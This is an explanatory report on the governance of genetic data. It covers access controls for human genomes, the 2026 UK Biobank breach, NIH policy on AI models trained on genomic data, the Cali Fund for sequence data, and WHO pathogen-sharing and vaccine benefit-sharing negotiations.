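Most individual human genomes went into controlled-access archives, mainly the NIH's dbGaP and the European Genome-phenome Archive. To get the data, a researcher describes a project, and the researcher's institution signs an agreement not to identify anyone or pass on the data. A data access committee then checks that the project fits what the participants consented to. If participants agreed only to cancer research, the committee should turn down a study of intelligence.

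A scientist who wants data from ten countries may therefore face ten committees, each with its own forms. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which researchers and medical institutions founded in 2013, writes common standards to make this easier, though it can't require anyone to adopt them. One standard is a set of machine-readable codes for the permitted uses of a dataset, which lets software match projects to data. Another is a digital "passport" that carries a researcher's approvals from one archive to the next.

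It also promoted Beacon, a service that reveals only whether a database contains a particular variant. In 2015 Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante calculated that about 5,000 queries could be enough to tell whether a given person was in a database of 1,000 people. As with Homer's method, the attacker must already have the person's DNA profile. Database managers can make the attack harder by limiting queries or requiring users to log in, which moves Beacon towards controlled access.

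### Consent and fairness

Open release also raised objections beyond privacy. From 1990, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to Arizona State University researchers for what they understood to be research on diabetes, which was common in the tribe. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration from Asia, which contradicted its own account of its origins. The consent form had referred broadly to behavioural and medical disorders, and the lead scientist maintained that it covered the work. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the samples, so no court decided whether such a form was enough.

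Removing names from the samples would not have prevented the harm in this case, because the findings about inbreeding affected the whole tribe, including members who never gave blood.

A dispute at the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British centre that had done much of the Human Genome Project's sequencing, was about money as well as consent. In 2019 whistleblowers accused it of planning to commercialise a chip for reading African DNA that it had developed with samples from African partners. Stellenbosch University in South Africa demanded its samples back, arguing that its agreements did not allow commercial use. The institute denied wrongdoing. Countries have also argued about payment for the genetic data of plants and microbes, where the provider is usually a state rather than a patient.

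Indigenous researchers responded to such cases with principles of their own. The best known are the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They give a community, as well as each individual in it, a say over how others use data about its members.

If every community sets its own terms, pooling data becomes slower, and groups already scarce in genetic databases may become scarcer. Most participants in genetic studies have European ancestry, so genetic tests often work less well for everyone else. But a community that expects no benefit has little reason to care about that, and the Havasupai case gave other tribes a good reason to refuse.

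### AI models trained on controlled genomes

Access committees approve people and projects, but it is less clear how to treat a generative AI model trained on the data, because the model may have memorised some of it. The NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) classifies such models, including their parameters, as "data derivatives", which fall under the same agreement as the data. Approved users may train models if the NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they must delete it when the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project. They may not enter controlled data into public AI tools.

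The NIH's rule is much stricter than the 1995 weather rule, which restricted a product only if users could easily recover the original data from it. The NIH set no such test, so a model that has memorised nothing is treated the same as one that reproduces its training data. This is simple to administer, but it stops researchers from publishing harmless and useful models and makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

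NIH presented these limits as temporary. In May 2025, it asked researchers how to prevent leaks while allowing wide use of AI (NIH, *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). That December, NIH (2025) proposed a single controlled-access policy for data from human participants, along with changes to its genomic rules.

### The UK Biobank breaches

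A rule requiring users to delete data, or a model, is only as effective as the archive's ability to check that they did. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on 500,000 British volunteers, learned this in 2026.

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, approved users downloaded data with names and other identifying details removed to their own computers, and promised to delete it afterwards. Some users later accidentally uploaded some of it to the public site GitHub while sharing their code. One such dataset held hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. UK Biobank had to send at least 80 legal takedown notices, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*.

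In 2024 UK Biobank moved nearly all users to a secure online platform where they could analyse the data without taking it away. The rules banned them from downloading individual records, but they could still download results, and nothing checked whether a file of "results" contained records. UK Biobank knew about this gap by 2025, when it agreed not to put family doctors' records on the platform until it had closed the gap.

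On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings that appeared relevant. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer individual records. A report by the charity's oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026) traced these three to projects at Chinese hospitals. At one hospital, a postgraduate not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, and at another, a temporary employee had done the same. These accounts come from the hospitals, and the committee says it had little chance to verify them.

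UK Biobank banned the investigators and institutions involved, and Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings. The charity believes that nobody bought the data, although its own contractor obtained one set of what appeared to be individual records. It knows of no volunteer who has been identified without their cooperation. The committee found a lack of hard evidence on the risk of re-identification and recommended new research that accounts for better AI models.

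The ban was the penalty set out in the access agreement, and it came after the data had left. The greater disruption was to researchers who had done nothing wrong. At the government's request, UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April. It emailed more than 28,000 researchers, some of whom complained of missed thesis deadlines and stalled projects. It initially told them to expect the platform to reopen in early May.

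Fewer volunteers withdrew than one might expect. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 whom the charity could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Earlier press reports about its data sharing with researchers in China had led 166 to leave, though no breach was involved.

The campaign group medConfidential calls the investigation neither comprehensive nor forensic in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, while an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre praised it for examining the whole chain of failures. The limited verification supports medConfidential's criticism on the facts of the thefts, but the committee was frank about Biobank's own mistakes.

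There is more agreement that vetting people beforehand is not enough. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that archives should keep overseeing data after they grant access and hold institutions responsible for what happens to it. A letter to *Nature*, *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), calls for an international accord with real-time auditing and penalties, because even a secure platform can't fully stop an authorised user from misusing data. In July, the British government issued guidance that covers applications from abroad, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026). Some governments go further and bar users from particular countries.

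UK Biobank accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations. The most important technical one is to check every file that leaves the platform, by hand at first and by software from early 2027. These checks don't cover older copies, and many research groups still hold data they downloaded before 2024, according to BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*. UK Biobank plans to confirm deletions and audit a sample of them, which its contracts allow.

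The phased reopening was due to start in September. In mid-November, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described it as upcoming, with closer vetting of researchers and their institutions. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites the university's users to a briefing on 16 December about what they may now take off the platform.

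## Who should pay for using genetic data from nature?

UK Biobank's volunteers chose to provide their genetic data, but for a plant, animal or microbe, the government of the country where it lives usually makes that choice.

The idea that users should pay for genetic material from nature is fairly new. Until the 1980s, most governments treated seeds and other genetic material as the common heritage of humanity, which anyone could collect. Companies, mostly in rich countries, patented what they made from this material and sometimes sold it back to the countries the material came from. Developing countries, home to most of the world's species, wanted a say in who could collect their genetic material and a share of the benefits. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity gave them both, at least in principle.

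### Sovereign rights and bilateral contracts

The convention's rules on sovereign rights and benefit-sharing apply to every UN member except the United States, which signed but never ratified it.

The Nagoya Protocol, a supplement that governments adopted in 2010, added procedures. For example, a German biologist who wants to collect heat-loving bacteria from a Kenyan lake applies for a Kenyan permit and signs a contract, which might promise training for Kenyan students, joint authorship of papers and a royalty on any product. Germany has to make sure that anyone who works with the bacteria on its territory has followed Kenya's rules.

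Such contracts have earned much less than their supporters hoped. In the best-known early deal, in 1991, the drug company Merck paid INBio, a Costa Rican research institute, about $1 million for samples of plants, insects and microbes and promised royalties on any resulting drug. No drug from the deal reached the market. Most samples never lead to a product, so a country that holds out for a high price may drive the collector away and earn nothing. Academic scientists with no product in mind often face the same paperwork as companies.

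### How sequence databases get round the contracts

After the German biologist sequences her bacteria, she deposits the sequences in a public database because journals and funders expect it. A detergent company searches the database for enzymes that work in hot water and finds a promising gene among thousands of candidates. It downloads the sequence without signing anything, orders a synthetic copy of the DNA, puts it into yeast and sells the enzyme the yeast makes.

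The biologist has earned nothing from the enzyme, but her contract binds her and not the company, which has never handled anything from Kenya.

Governments disagree about whether the company owes Kenya anything, and the convention's definition of genetic material supports either reading. It defines genetic material as material "containing functional units of heredity", and a text file of letters is not obviously material. Many companies and rich countries have concluded that the duty to share benefits ends with the physical sample. Many developing countries reply that sequencing is a use of the sample, so later profits are benefits from that use.

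Kenya's contract with the biologist could ban publishing the sequence. That would protect Kenya's claim, but other scientists, including Kenyan ones, would lose the data, and the company might find a similar enzyme elsewhere. Kenya could also demand a contract for every download. But the company may compare sequences from dozens of countries and combine features of several in its product, and nobody has a good way to divide the credit. Often nobody knows which countries to credit. Governments noted in 2024 that records of where sequences came from are "often incomplete or unrepresentative" (Convention on Biological Diversity, decision 16/2).

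### The plant treaty, an earlier attempt

Plant breeders had this problem before sequence databases mattered much. Veery, a wheat developed in Mexico, descends from 51 parent lines from 26 countries. If each country had negotiated its own contract, the breeders would probably have given up.

In 2001 governments agreed on the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, usually called the plant treaty. It put 64 crops and forage plants, including wheat, rice and potatoes, into a shared system. A breeder who orders seed from a participating gene bank accepts a standard contract, which governments adopted in 2006, instead of negotiating terms. Payments go into a common fund that supports farmers and conservation in developing countries, whichever country the seed came from.

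The contract's main payment is 0.77% of sales. A company owes it if it sells a variety that contains material from the system and stops others from using that variety for research and breeding, usually with a patent. If others remain free to breed from the variety, payment is voluntary. A company can instead pay 0.5% of its sales of the whole crop for ten years, whether or not it restricts the use of its varieties, but almost no companies have chosen this option.

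The first substantial payment came in 2018, when the Dutch vegetable seed company Nunhems paid about $119,000. By then gene banks had sent out millions of samples under the contract. Governments, rather than seed companies, have supplied most of the fund's money.

Part of the reason is that breeding a new variety can take ten years or more. But the contract also makes payment easy to avoid. In many countries, breeders protect new varieties with a special right that still lets competitors breed from them, so the breeders owe nothing. Others can use seed from their own collections or from a source outside the system. The contract is legally binding, so the plant treaty's problem is more with what triggers a payment than with whether anyone can enforce the contract.

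Governments have been trying to fix this since 2013. The main proposal is a subscription under which a company would pay a small share of all its seed sales and could then use anything in the system. The talks also covered adding more crops and charging for sequence data. They collapsed in Rome in 2019, and a new round ended in Lima in November 2025 without agreement on the reforms.

### The Cali Fund's rules

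The biodiversity convention's members applied the subscription idea for sequence data much more widely. In Montreal in December 2022, they agreed in decision 15/9 to set up a mechanism, including a global fund, for sharing benefits from digital sequence information (DSI). They also accepted that tracking every sequence was impractical.

Two years later, in Cali, Colombia, they settled the terms in decision 16/2. According to the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, delegates adopted it at around 7:30 in the morning after an all-night session. India had raised concerns about the text. So many delegates then left that the conference lost its quorum and had to stop.

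The central idea is a levy, a payment set by a company's revenue or profit and not by which data it used. Nobody has to work out whether an enzyme came from Kenya or Peru. For a company, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. It considers whether it benefits commercially, directly or indirectly, from publicly available sequence data. Data under a contract that forbids free release falls outside the mechanism, and so does data for which another treaty already provides benefit-sharing.
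2. It averages its accounts over three years. It is large enough to be asked for money if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit.
3. It pays 1% of its profit or 0.1% of its revenue for the year.
4. It receives a certificate that it has shared its monetary benefits for that year.

The table applies these rules to four invented companies.

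| Company | Assets | Sales | Profit | Thresholds exceeded | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large drug maker | $40 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | 3 | $50 million | $20 million |
| Seed company | $100 million | $80 million | $4 million | 2 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Biotech firm making a loss | $200 million | $60 million | None | 2 | Nothing | $60,000 |
| Start-up | $30 million | $2 million | None | 1 | Not asked | Not asked |

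The two rates, 1% of profit and 0.1% of revenue, give the same sum when profit is 10% of revenue. Decision 16/2 leaves open who chooses between them. If companies choose, those with profits above 10% of revenue will pay the revenue rate, and those making a loss will choose the profit rate and pay nothing.

Universities and the operators of public databases don't have to pay, but governments expect database operators to tell users about the fund and ask depositors for the country of origin, if known. The databases remain open, which was a condition for most scientists and many governments. In effect, providers give up control over individual sequences in exchange for a claim on payments from the industry as a whole.

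At least half of the fund's money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, for needs they identify. They can receive it through their governments or directly through institutions they choose, although national law can limit this. The rest is meant mainly for conservation and scientific capacity in developing countries.

### Which companies the list covers

An annex to the decision names seven sectors that may benefit from sequence data: pharmaceuticals; food and health supplements; cosmetics; animal and plant breeding; biotechnology; laboratory equipment for sequencing; and information, scientific and technical services related to digital sequence information, "including artificial intelligence".

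AI is thus an example within the last sector, not its own sector. A firm that trains a model on public protein sequences and sells access to it clearly fits. The maker of a general chatbot fits only if its service counts as related to sequence data, which is harder to argue even if its training data included some sequences. The list is only indicative, however, and a company in a listed sector owes nothing if it uses no sequence data, directly or indirectly. Whether an AI company should pay therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "indirectly", which governments have not agreed on.

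They also avoided making payment mandatory. Companies "should" contribute, the same weak wording that the 1995 weather agreement used for additional data, and governments are only invited to encourage contributions through laws or incentives. IISD (2024), a think tank that reports on UN negotiations, noted that parts of the mechanism were non-binding and its rates indicative.

### What the fund has collected

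The Cali Fund had received $7,085 by 20 October 2026, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Three companies had paid: Prozomix, a British enzyme firm, gave $5,000; E-BIOM of Belgium gave $1,085; and TierraViva AI, also British, gave $1,000. Two others had pledged a further $3,571.

A company with $50 million in sales would owe $50,000 at the revenue rate of 0.1%, about seven times the total paid worldwide in 20 months.

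The fund's designers had mentioned $1 billion a year. UN documents gave a range of $1 billion to $10 billion, as Sherrington and Healy (2026) report in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund*, an investigation for the news site DeSmog. Raising $1 billion at 0.1% of revenue would require payments from companies with a combined revenue of $1 trillion. Worldwide drug sales alone exceed that, so $1 billion was possible if nearly all the big companies took part. Raising $10 billion would require $10 trillion in revenue, or $1 trillion in profit, and was never likely from a voluntary scheme. The UK BioIndustry Association, which represents about 600 biotech and life sciences companies, had some reason to call expectations for the fund "unrealistically high" in March 2025.

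### Why companies have not paid

Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. Even a company that thinks the levy is fair would have higher costs than its rivals if it paid $20 million and they paid nothing, and its payment would do very little for nature. Governments have a similar problem. A country that made the levy compulsory would burden its own companies first, and the United States, which has the world's largest biotech industry, is outside the convention altogether. An adviser at the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had a law encouraging contributions, or was even discussing one.

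Companies also fear paying twice. The certificate protects them from further claims only within the UN mechanism, and decision 16/2 expressly does not affect national laws. Brazil's 2015 biodiversity law, for instance, covers genetic information as well as samples and can require a company to pay 1% of its net revenue from a finished product. Governments with such laws are invited to align them with the fund, but they don't have to. The Nagoya Protocol's members only took note of the mechanism (Convention on Biological Diversity), so their bilateral contracts continue alongside it.

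The certificate's release from payment is worth buying only in countries with a law on sequence data, because nobody could force a company to pay elsewhere. Even in countries with such a law, the company can't be sure that officials will accept the certificate.

A director at WWF-India says some companies have asked for safeguards on how the money is spent. The request is reasonable, but it can't explain much of the shortfall, since a company with no other objection could have made a small first payment to see how it was used.

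The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA), the drug industry's global lobby group, has more basic objections. In the consultation response that Sherrington and Healy obtained, it called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. It called the rates "premature" and "commercially unrealistic", said they had been set without rational analysis, and wanted companies to choose how much they give. It also asked for guarantees that contributions would stay voluntary and replace any payment for sequence data under national or international law.

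The complaint about analysis is partly right. Governments wrote the rates into decision 16/2 and, in the same decision, commissioned a study of how the rates would affect income and competitiveness. But they called the rates indicative for that reason, and planned to finalize them in 2026 once they had the study.

Guilherme Cintra of IFPMA told AFP that the mechanism relies on inaccurate assumptions about how companies use the data to discover medicines. A drug company may check a target against public sequences early on, then spend ten years and a great deal of money on chemistry and clinical trials. The sequences are useful, but it is hard to say how much of the drug's value comes from them. The company's other products may get none of their value from the sequences, but a charge on total revenue would still include their sales.

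Supporters of the levy can answer that it is low and broad because nobody can measure each sequence's contribution. Charging only for products that relied on sequence data would be fairer to companies that also sell other products, but someone would have to identify those products, largely from the company's own records, and the company would have an incentive to find few of them. The plant treaty charges by product, and breeders have mostly found ways to avoid owing anything.

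The two sides are further apart on whether payment should be compulsory. An Lambrechts of Greenpeace International told Sherrington and Healy that the tiny sums and the industry's delays show voluntary contributions are "simply not delivering". The receipts support her, since only three companies paid during the 20 months when they could already choose any amount. IFPMA's position would leave the fund with neither a rate nor the prospect of a law requiring payment.

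Landry is more cautious and says that the small sum doesn't on its own decide whether the mechanism is a success or a failure. Twenty months is short for a UN fund, and the rules on certificates were unfinished throughout. The receipts show that few companies will pay while payment is optional and brings them no legal protection, but they are little guide to how a compulsory levy would do. The plant treaty had an enforceable contract with a narrow trigger, and the Cali Fund has a broad charge that nobody can enforce, so governments have yet to try a charge that is both broad and binding.

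### The Yerevan conference

The convention's members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. They had been due to set the thresholds, the rates and a formula for distributing the money.

Preparatory talks in August had already turned to a charge based on products or services (United Nations, transcript of the talks). In Yerevan, Egypt, speaking for the African countries, argued that governments should take a stronger role and not leave companies to decide alone whether to contribute. Russia stressed that payment was voluntary and suggested using products to identify who might pay. Both positions come from automatic transcripts cited in EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026).

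With two days left, ministers still had to settle some of the main points. In a letter inviting them to talks on 28 October, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11*, the COP17 President asked whether companies should pay based on total revenue or have the option of counting only revenue from products that use sequence data. The President also asked whether to issue certificates immediately or wait for a review, and whether to start distributing money before the formula was final.

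The president's draft decision (Convention on Biological Diversity) contains a compromise on each of these. Countries signed off on all the major texts when the conference closed on 31 October, as Carbon Brief reports, though negotiators may have changed the draft's wording before they adopted it. Its main provisions were these:

- **Rates.** Governments would keep the existing rates as indicative, pass the study on rates to a later meeting and commission another on charging by product or service.
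- **"Direct and indirect use".** Governments, companies and communities would submit their views on what the phrase means. The draft offers no definition.
- **Certificates.** The fund's steering committee would issue yearly certificates on a temporary basis, to encourage payment. Only companies that pay money at the agreed rates would qualify. Governments would report what they would have to change in their own laws to recognise a certificate.
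- **Working group.** A new group, open to all governments, would develop the mechanism further and report to the next conference, in Quito in 2028, if there is money for it to meet.

The temporary certificates are the most useful of these for a company that wants to pay, because they would give it a document to show a national regulator, though they don't bind the regulator. Under the draft, a company that disputes whether it uses any sequence data can keep disputing it until at least 2028, and a drug maker hoping for a cheaper product-based charge has a reason to wait.

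The draft also includes a temporary formula for distributing the money. Half would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, with a tenth of that half reserved for those in developed countries. The other half would go to the governments of developing countries and economies in transition. These governments would share 20% of their half equally and 10% according to national income, with more for poorer countries. The remaining 70% would depend on an index of each country's importance to global biodiversity, so a large tropical country would receive far more than a small dry one.

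No money could be paid out under this formula until the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected before the conference opened. Even then, if 150 countries qualified, the equal share would be about $100,000 each.

Groups that speak for providers want more than money. The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society organisations, warned governments in Yerevan that the mechanism must not become another way to extract and commercialise the global South's genetic resources without consent (Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026)). It demanded that provider countries and communities have a real say in how others generate, access and use sequence data. A levy can't give them that, however much money it raises, because it lets everyone use the data first. A community that objects to a particular use, as the Havasupai did, would receive a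 share of the fund but could not refuse that use.

Conservation funding as a whole did better in Yerevan. Governments and other bodies announced nearly $2 billion in new money for biodiversity, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The total included $560 million through the Global Environment Facility, to which governments contribute, and over $330 million through a fund meant to attract private investment.

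## Why did sharing viruses become a dispute over vaccines?

Companies can often download the sequence of a gene they want from a Kenyan microbe, which leaves Kenya with little to bargain with. But in 2006, making a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu still required the virus itself. Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, stopped sending samples.

### Indonesia's refusal

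Until then, countries had sent flu viruses to the WHO's network without a contract. National laboratories forwarded samples to a few reference laboratories, mostly in rich countries. The reference laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing, picked strains for vaccines and passed them on to manufacturers. The countries that sent samples got analysis and advice in return, but no claim on any vaccine.

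Late in 2006, Indonesian officials learned that an Australian company had developed an experimental H5N1 vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The company had obtained the strain through the WHO network without anyone asking Indonesia. WHO had promised in guidance from March 2005 that reference laboratories would not pass viruses outside the network without permission from the country that sent them. Indonesia therefore had a good complaint about consent, whether or not its later demands were justified.

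Indonesia's larger complaint was that it expected to provide the virus and then be unable to buy the vaccine. The world's factories could make only a few hundred million doses of flu vaccine a year, for more than six billion people, and rich countries were already placing orders.

Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, wanted guaranteed access to affordable vaccines and a contract for each virus transfer that barred commercial use without Indonesia's consent. She based these demands on states' sovereign rights under the Convention on Biological Diversity. In February 2007 her ministry signed a preliminary deal with the American company Baxter for help making vaccines.

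WHO officials and the US government replied that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because laboratories need recent viruses to spot drug resistance and keep tests and vaccines up to date. Critics also doubted the legal claim, since the convention is meant to conserve living things and conservation is not the goal with bird flu. The International Health Regulations seemed a better fit, but that treaty requires countries to share information about outbreaks and doesn't clearly mention samples.

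The critics were right about the danger, but they offered no solution to the supply problem. In May 2007 the WHO's assembly opened negotiations on new terms, and Indonesia sent samples only occasionally while they continued. In 2009, before the negotiators finished, another flu virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic. Rich countries had bought most of the vaccine in advance. The WHO delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but mostly in 2010, after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

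### The PIP Framework

Governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in May 2011. It covers flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, such as H5N1, but not seasonal flu.

Laboratories in the WHO network exchange these viruses under one standard contract, which also tells them not to seek patents on the viruses. A manufacturer that wants the viruses signs a different contract, with WHO. Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments:

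- donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to WHO
- reserve at least 10% of it for WHO at affordable prices
- donate courses of antiviral drugs
- reserve courses of antiviral drugs at affordable prices
- license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- grant such licences without royalties

Under the vaccine commitments, WHO gets its share of each batch as it leaves the factory, rather than after rich customers have had theirs. Makers of diagnostic tests choose one commitment from a similar list, and universities only have to consider contributing.

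Companies that use the network also make a yearly payment. Governments set the total at half the network's running costs, or about $28 million, and the companies divide it among themselves. Those that sell more flu products pay more. Most of the money goes to laboratories, surveillance and planning in poorer countries.

By the early 2020s WHO had contracts with more than a dozen makers of vaccines and antivirals, and expected them to supply over 400 million vaccine doses in a pandemic. That would be one dose for about one person in 20, and many people would probably need two. It is still about five times what WHO delivered after 2009. The yearly payment is also large by the standards of benefit-sharing, since one year's payment is about 4,000 times what the Cali Fund had collected by October 2026.

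Flu vaccine makers have an unusual reason to pay because they depend every year on the WHO network, which picks the strains for the seasonal vaccine and supplies viruses to grow it from. A drug company that searches a public sequence database does not depend on a single supplier in this way, and neither would the maker of a vaccine against a disease that nobody has seen yet. Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, note that companies have little incentive to invest in pandemic products when no pandemic is in sight.

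No flu pandemic has started since 2009, so no manufacturer has had to deliver the promised doses. In a pandemic, the country where the doses are made might keep them, as India did with much of its COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. The PIP contracts bind the manufacturer but not that country's government.

The framework's definition of the materials it covers includes viruses, patient specimens and extracted genes, but not sequence data. When H7N9 bird flu appeared in China in March 2013, Chinese scientists posted its sequences online, and researchers in the United States used them to synthesise a vaccine virus within days, before any physical sample had reached them. A company that works only from sequences never receives material that requires it to sign an agreement. Governments have discussed this gap for years without closing it.

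### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

COVID-19 made the problem much harder to ignore. Chinese scientists published the first genome of the virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine from the sequence within days. The PIP Framework did not apply because it covers only flu. Caribbean governments told negotiators in July 2026 that pathogens and sequences had been shared promptly during the pandemic, yet small island states were last in line for vaccines because they had little money to spend, according to Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) in the Third World Network report *WHO: Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*.

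The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 extends the PIP idea to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and to their sequences. Under Article 12, manufacturers that take part will sign contracts with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, they are to make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they produce them. They must donate at least half of that, or 10% of production, and WHO can buy the rest at affordable prices. The 20% is a target, and the treaty allows for manufacturers' differing capacities.

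The treaty binds states and doesn't require any manufacturer to take part. It therefore left the terms for companies, laboratories and databases to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS).

Its promises are also much weaker for public health emergencies of international concern, which WHO can declare over outbreaks that never become pandemics. For these emergencies, Article 12 requires only that the system include "options regarding access" to vaccines, drugs and tests, with no fixed share. Countries in central Africa, where the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola was spreading in 2026, could supply the virus and get nothing from the 20% rule, because Ebola may never cause a pandemic.

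### The missed deadline

Negotiations on the annex began in July 2025 and were supposed to finish by May 2026. In December 2025 the African countries and an alliance called the Group for Equity proposed draft contracts. The two groups together represent more than 80 countries and about three quarters of the world's population. Munoz Tellez and Syam describe the drafts in an April 2026 policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries.

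Under these drafts, anyone who wanted a virus or its sequence would first have to accept a contract. Users could work on pandemic prevention and response, but would need the provider's consent for anything else. Nobody could patent the material or anything developed from it. Manufacturers would reserve 20% of production in international emergencies as well as in pandemics. Companies would also pay up to 1.5% of the gross revenue from each product that used the material, so a vaccine with sales of $10 billion a year could cost its maker $150 million a year. That rate is 15 times the Cali Fund's 0.1%, though it applies only to sales of those products and not to the whole company's sales.

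In March 2026, the officials who run the talks circulated a simpler draft. Developing countries refused to use it as the basis for negotiation. Munoz Tellez and Syam complain that it required governments to share pathogens but did not require them to make companies share anything. The draft had also dropped a proposal that governments would have no duty to share until enough manufacturers had signed contracts.

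The negotiators gave up on meeting the deadline on 1 May. Buder reports that on 22 May the assembly extended the talks by a year, to May 2027. WHO says that countries cannot sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until the annex is finished, so the 20% promise doesn't bind anyone yet.

The extension did give developing countries something. It requires negotiators to develop legally binding contracts, as Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute points out in Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*. Her colleague Daniela Morich adds that the European Union (EU) has become more willing to accept some benefit-sharing in emergencies short of a pandemic. Governments still disagree about money. Some think companies should cover only the system's running costs, while others want payments that rise with sales.

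### Two models

In July 2026, negotiators compared two designs. South Africa presented a "federated" model for the Africa Group, and Spain presented a "hybrid" model that other delegations treat as the EU's. Buder notes that both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, recognised sequence databases and legally binding contracts. They differ over where materials and data should be held, under what conditions they should be shared and when the duty to share benefits begins.

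| | Federated model (Africa Group) | Hybrid model (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequence data sits | In national or regional databases, linked through a WHO hub | In databases that WHO recognises, including existing ones |
| Who may see it | Users who have registered with the hub and accepted the terms | Anyone or only registered users, depending on the database |
| When manufacturers must commit to sharing benefits | Before access | Before access, after it or not at all, as the provider chooses |

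In the federated model, a user registers once and receives a single credential. The hub sends each request to the country or region that holds the data. Researchers run their analysis there and take away only the results, unless the provider allows downloads. A manufacturer must also sign a contract with WHO, agreeing to donate 10% of its products and supply another 10% at cost.

European governments worry that this would slow scientists down in an outbreak. The African proposal cites a European network for human genomes, which works in a similar way across 22 countries and answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*. Half an hour is fast enough for almost anything in an outbreak, so delays are more likely to come from the terms that each country may add, which users must accept before they get results. A researcher comparing viruses from 30 countries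 might have to read 30 sets of terms, much like geneticists who apply to one data access committee after another.

Countries also probably could not keep custody of their sequences this way. An epidemiologist can track a virus's spread from results alone, but a company that wants to make a vaccine usually needs the sequence of at least the part of the virus that the vaccine imitates. Once the company has that sequence, the provider has to rely on the contract.

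The hybrid model lets the provider choose among three sets of terms, which Spain's slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), label green, orange and red. Under green, users get the virus or sequence with no duty to share benefits, though WHO would try to offer them incentives to sign a contract. Under orange, they promise to sign one later. Under red, they must sign before they get either. Countries could also share pathogens outside the system, on whatever terms they negotiated.

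Scientists already do something close to this. Moon's colleague Adam Strobeyko describes two outbreaks in 2026 in which researchers used the same database, Pathoplexus. A team in Switzerland released hantavirus sequences with no restrictions, while Ugandan and Congolese scientists made their Ebola sequences visible to everyone but limited how others could use them. He concludes that no single set of rules can cover every pathogen database.

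Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, whose organisation opposes the hybrid model, find a real weakness in the orange route. The route resembles an existing EU rule that lets laboratories receive dangerous pathogens quickly and settle the benefit-sharing contract afterwards. But unlike the EU rule, the hybrid model sets no deadline for the contract, and it has no penalty for a company that never signs. Some of the databases would also let people download sequences anonymously after clicking to accept the terms, so WHO would have to identify them before it could ask them for anything.

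Munoz Tellez and Syam make a broader objection. If laboratories in several countries isolate variants of a new virus, some may release theirs on the open green route while others insist on a contract under the red one. Manufacturers will use the green samples where they can, and countries that ask for a contract will find that nobody needs theirs. Munoz Tellez and Syam were criticising an earlier version of the model, in which users on the open route accepted no terms at all. The July version requires a binding agreement for every shipment of physical samples, but their objection still applies because the green route carries no duty to share benefits.

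### What governments agreed by November

Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the start of the September session asked for contracts. The negotiators spent much of that week discussing which pathogens the annex should cover. They moved towards using both a list of known pathogens and criteria for new ones, but made no such progress on whether this would be the complete definition. Most rich countries wanted the definition left open, while many developing countries wanted it closed so that they would know exactly what they had to share.

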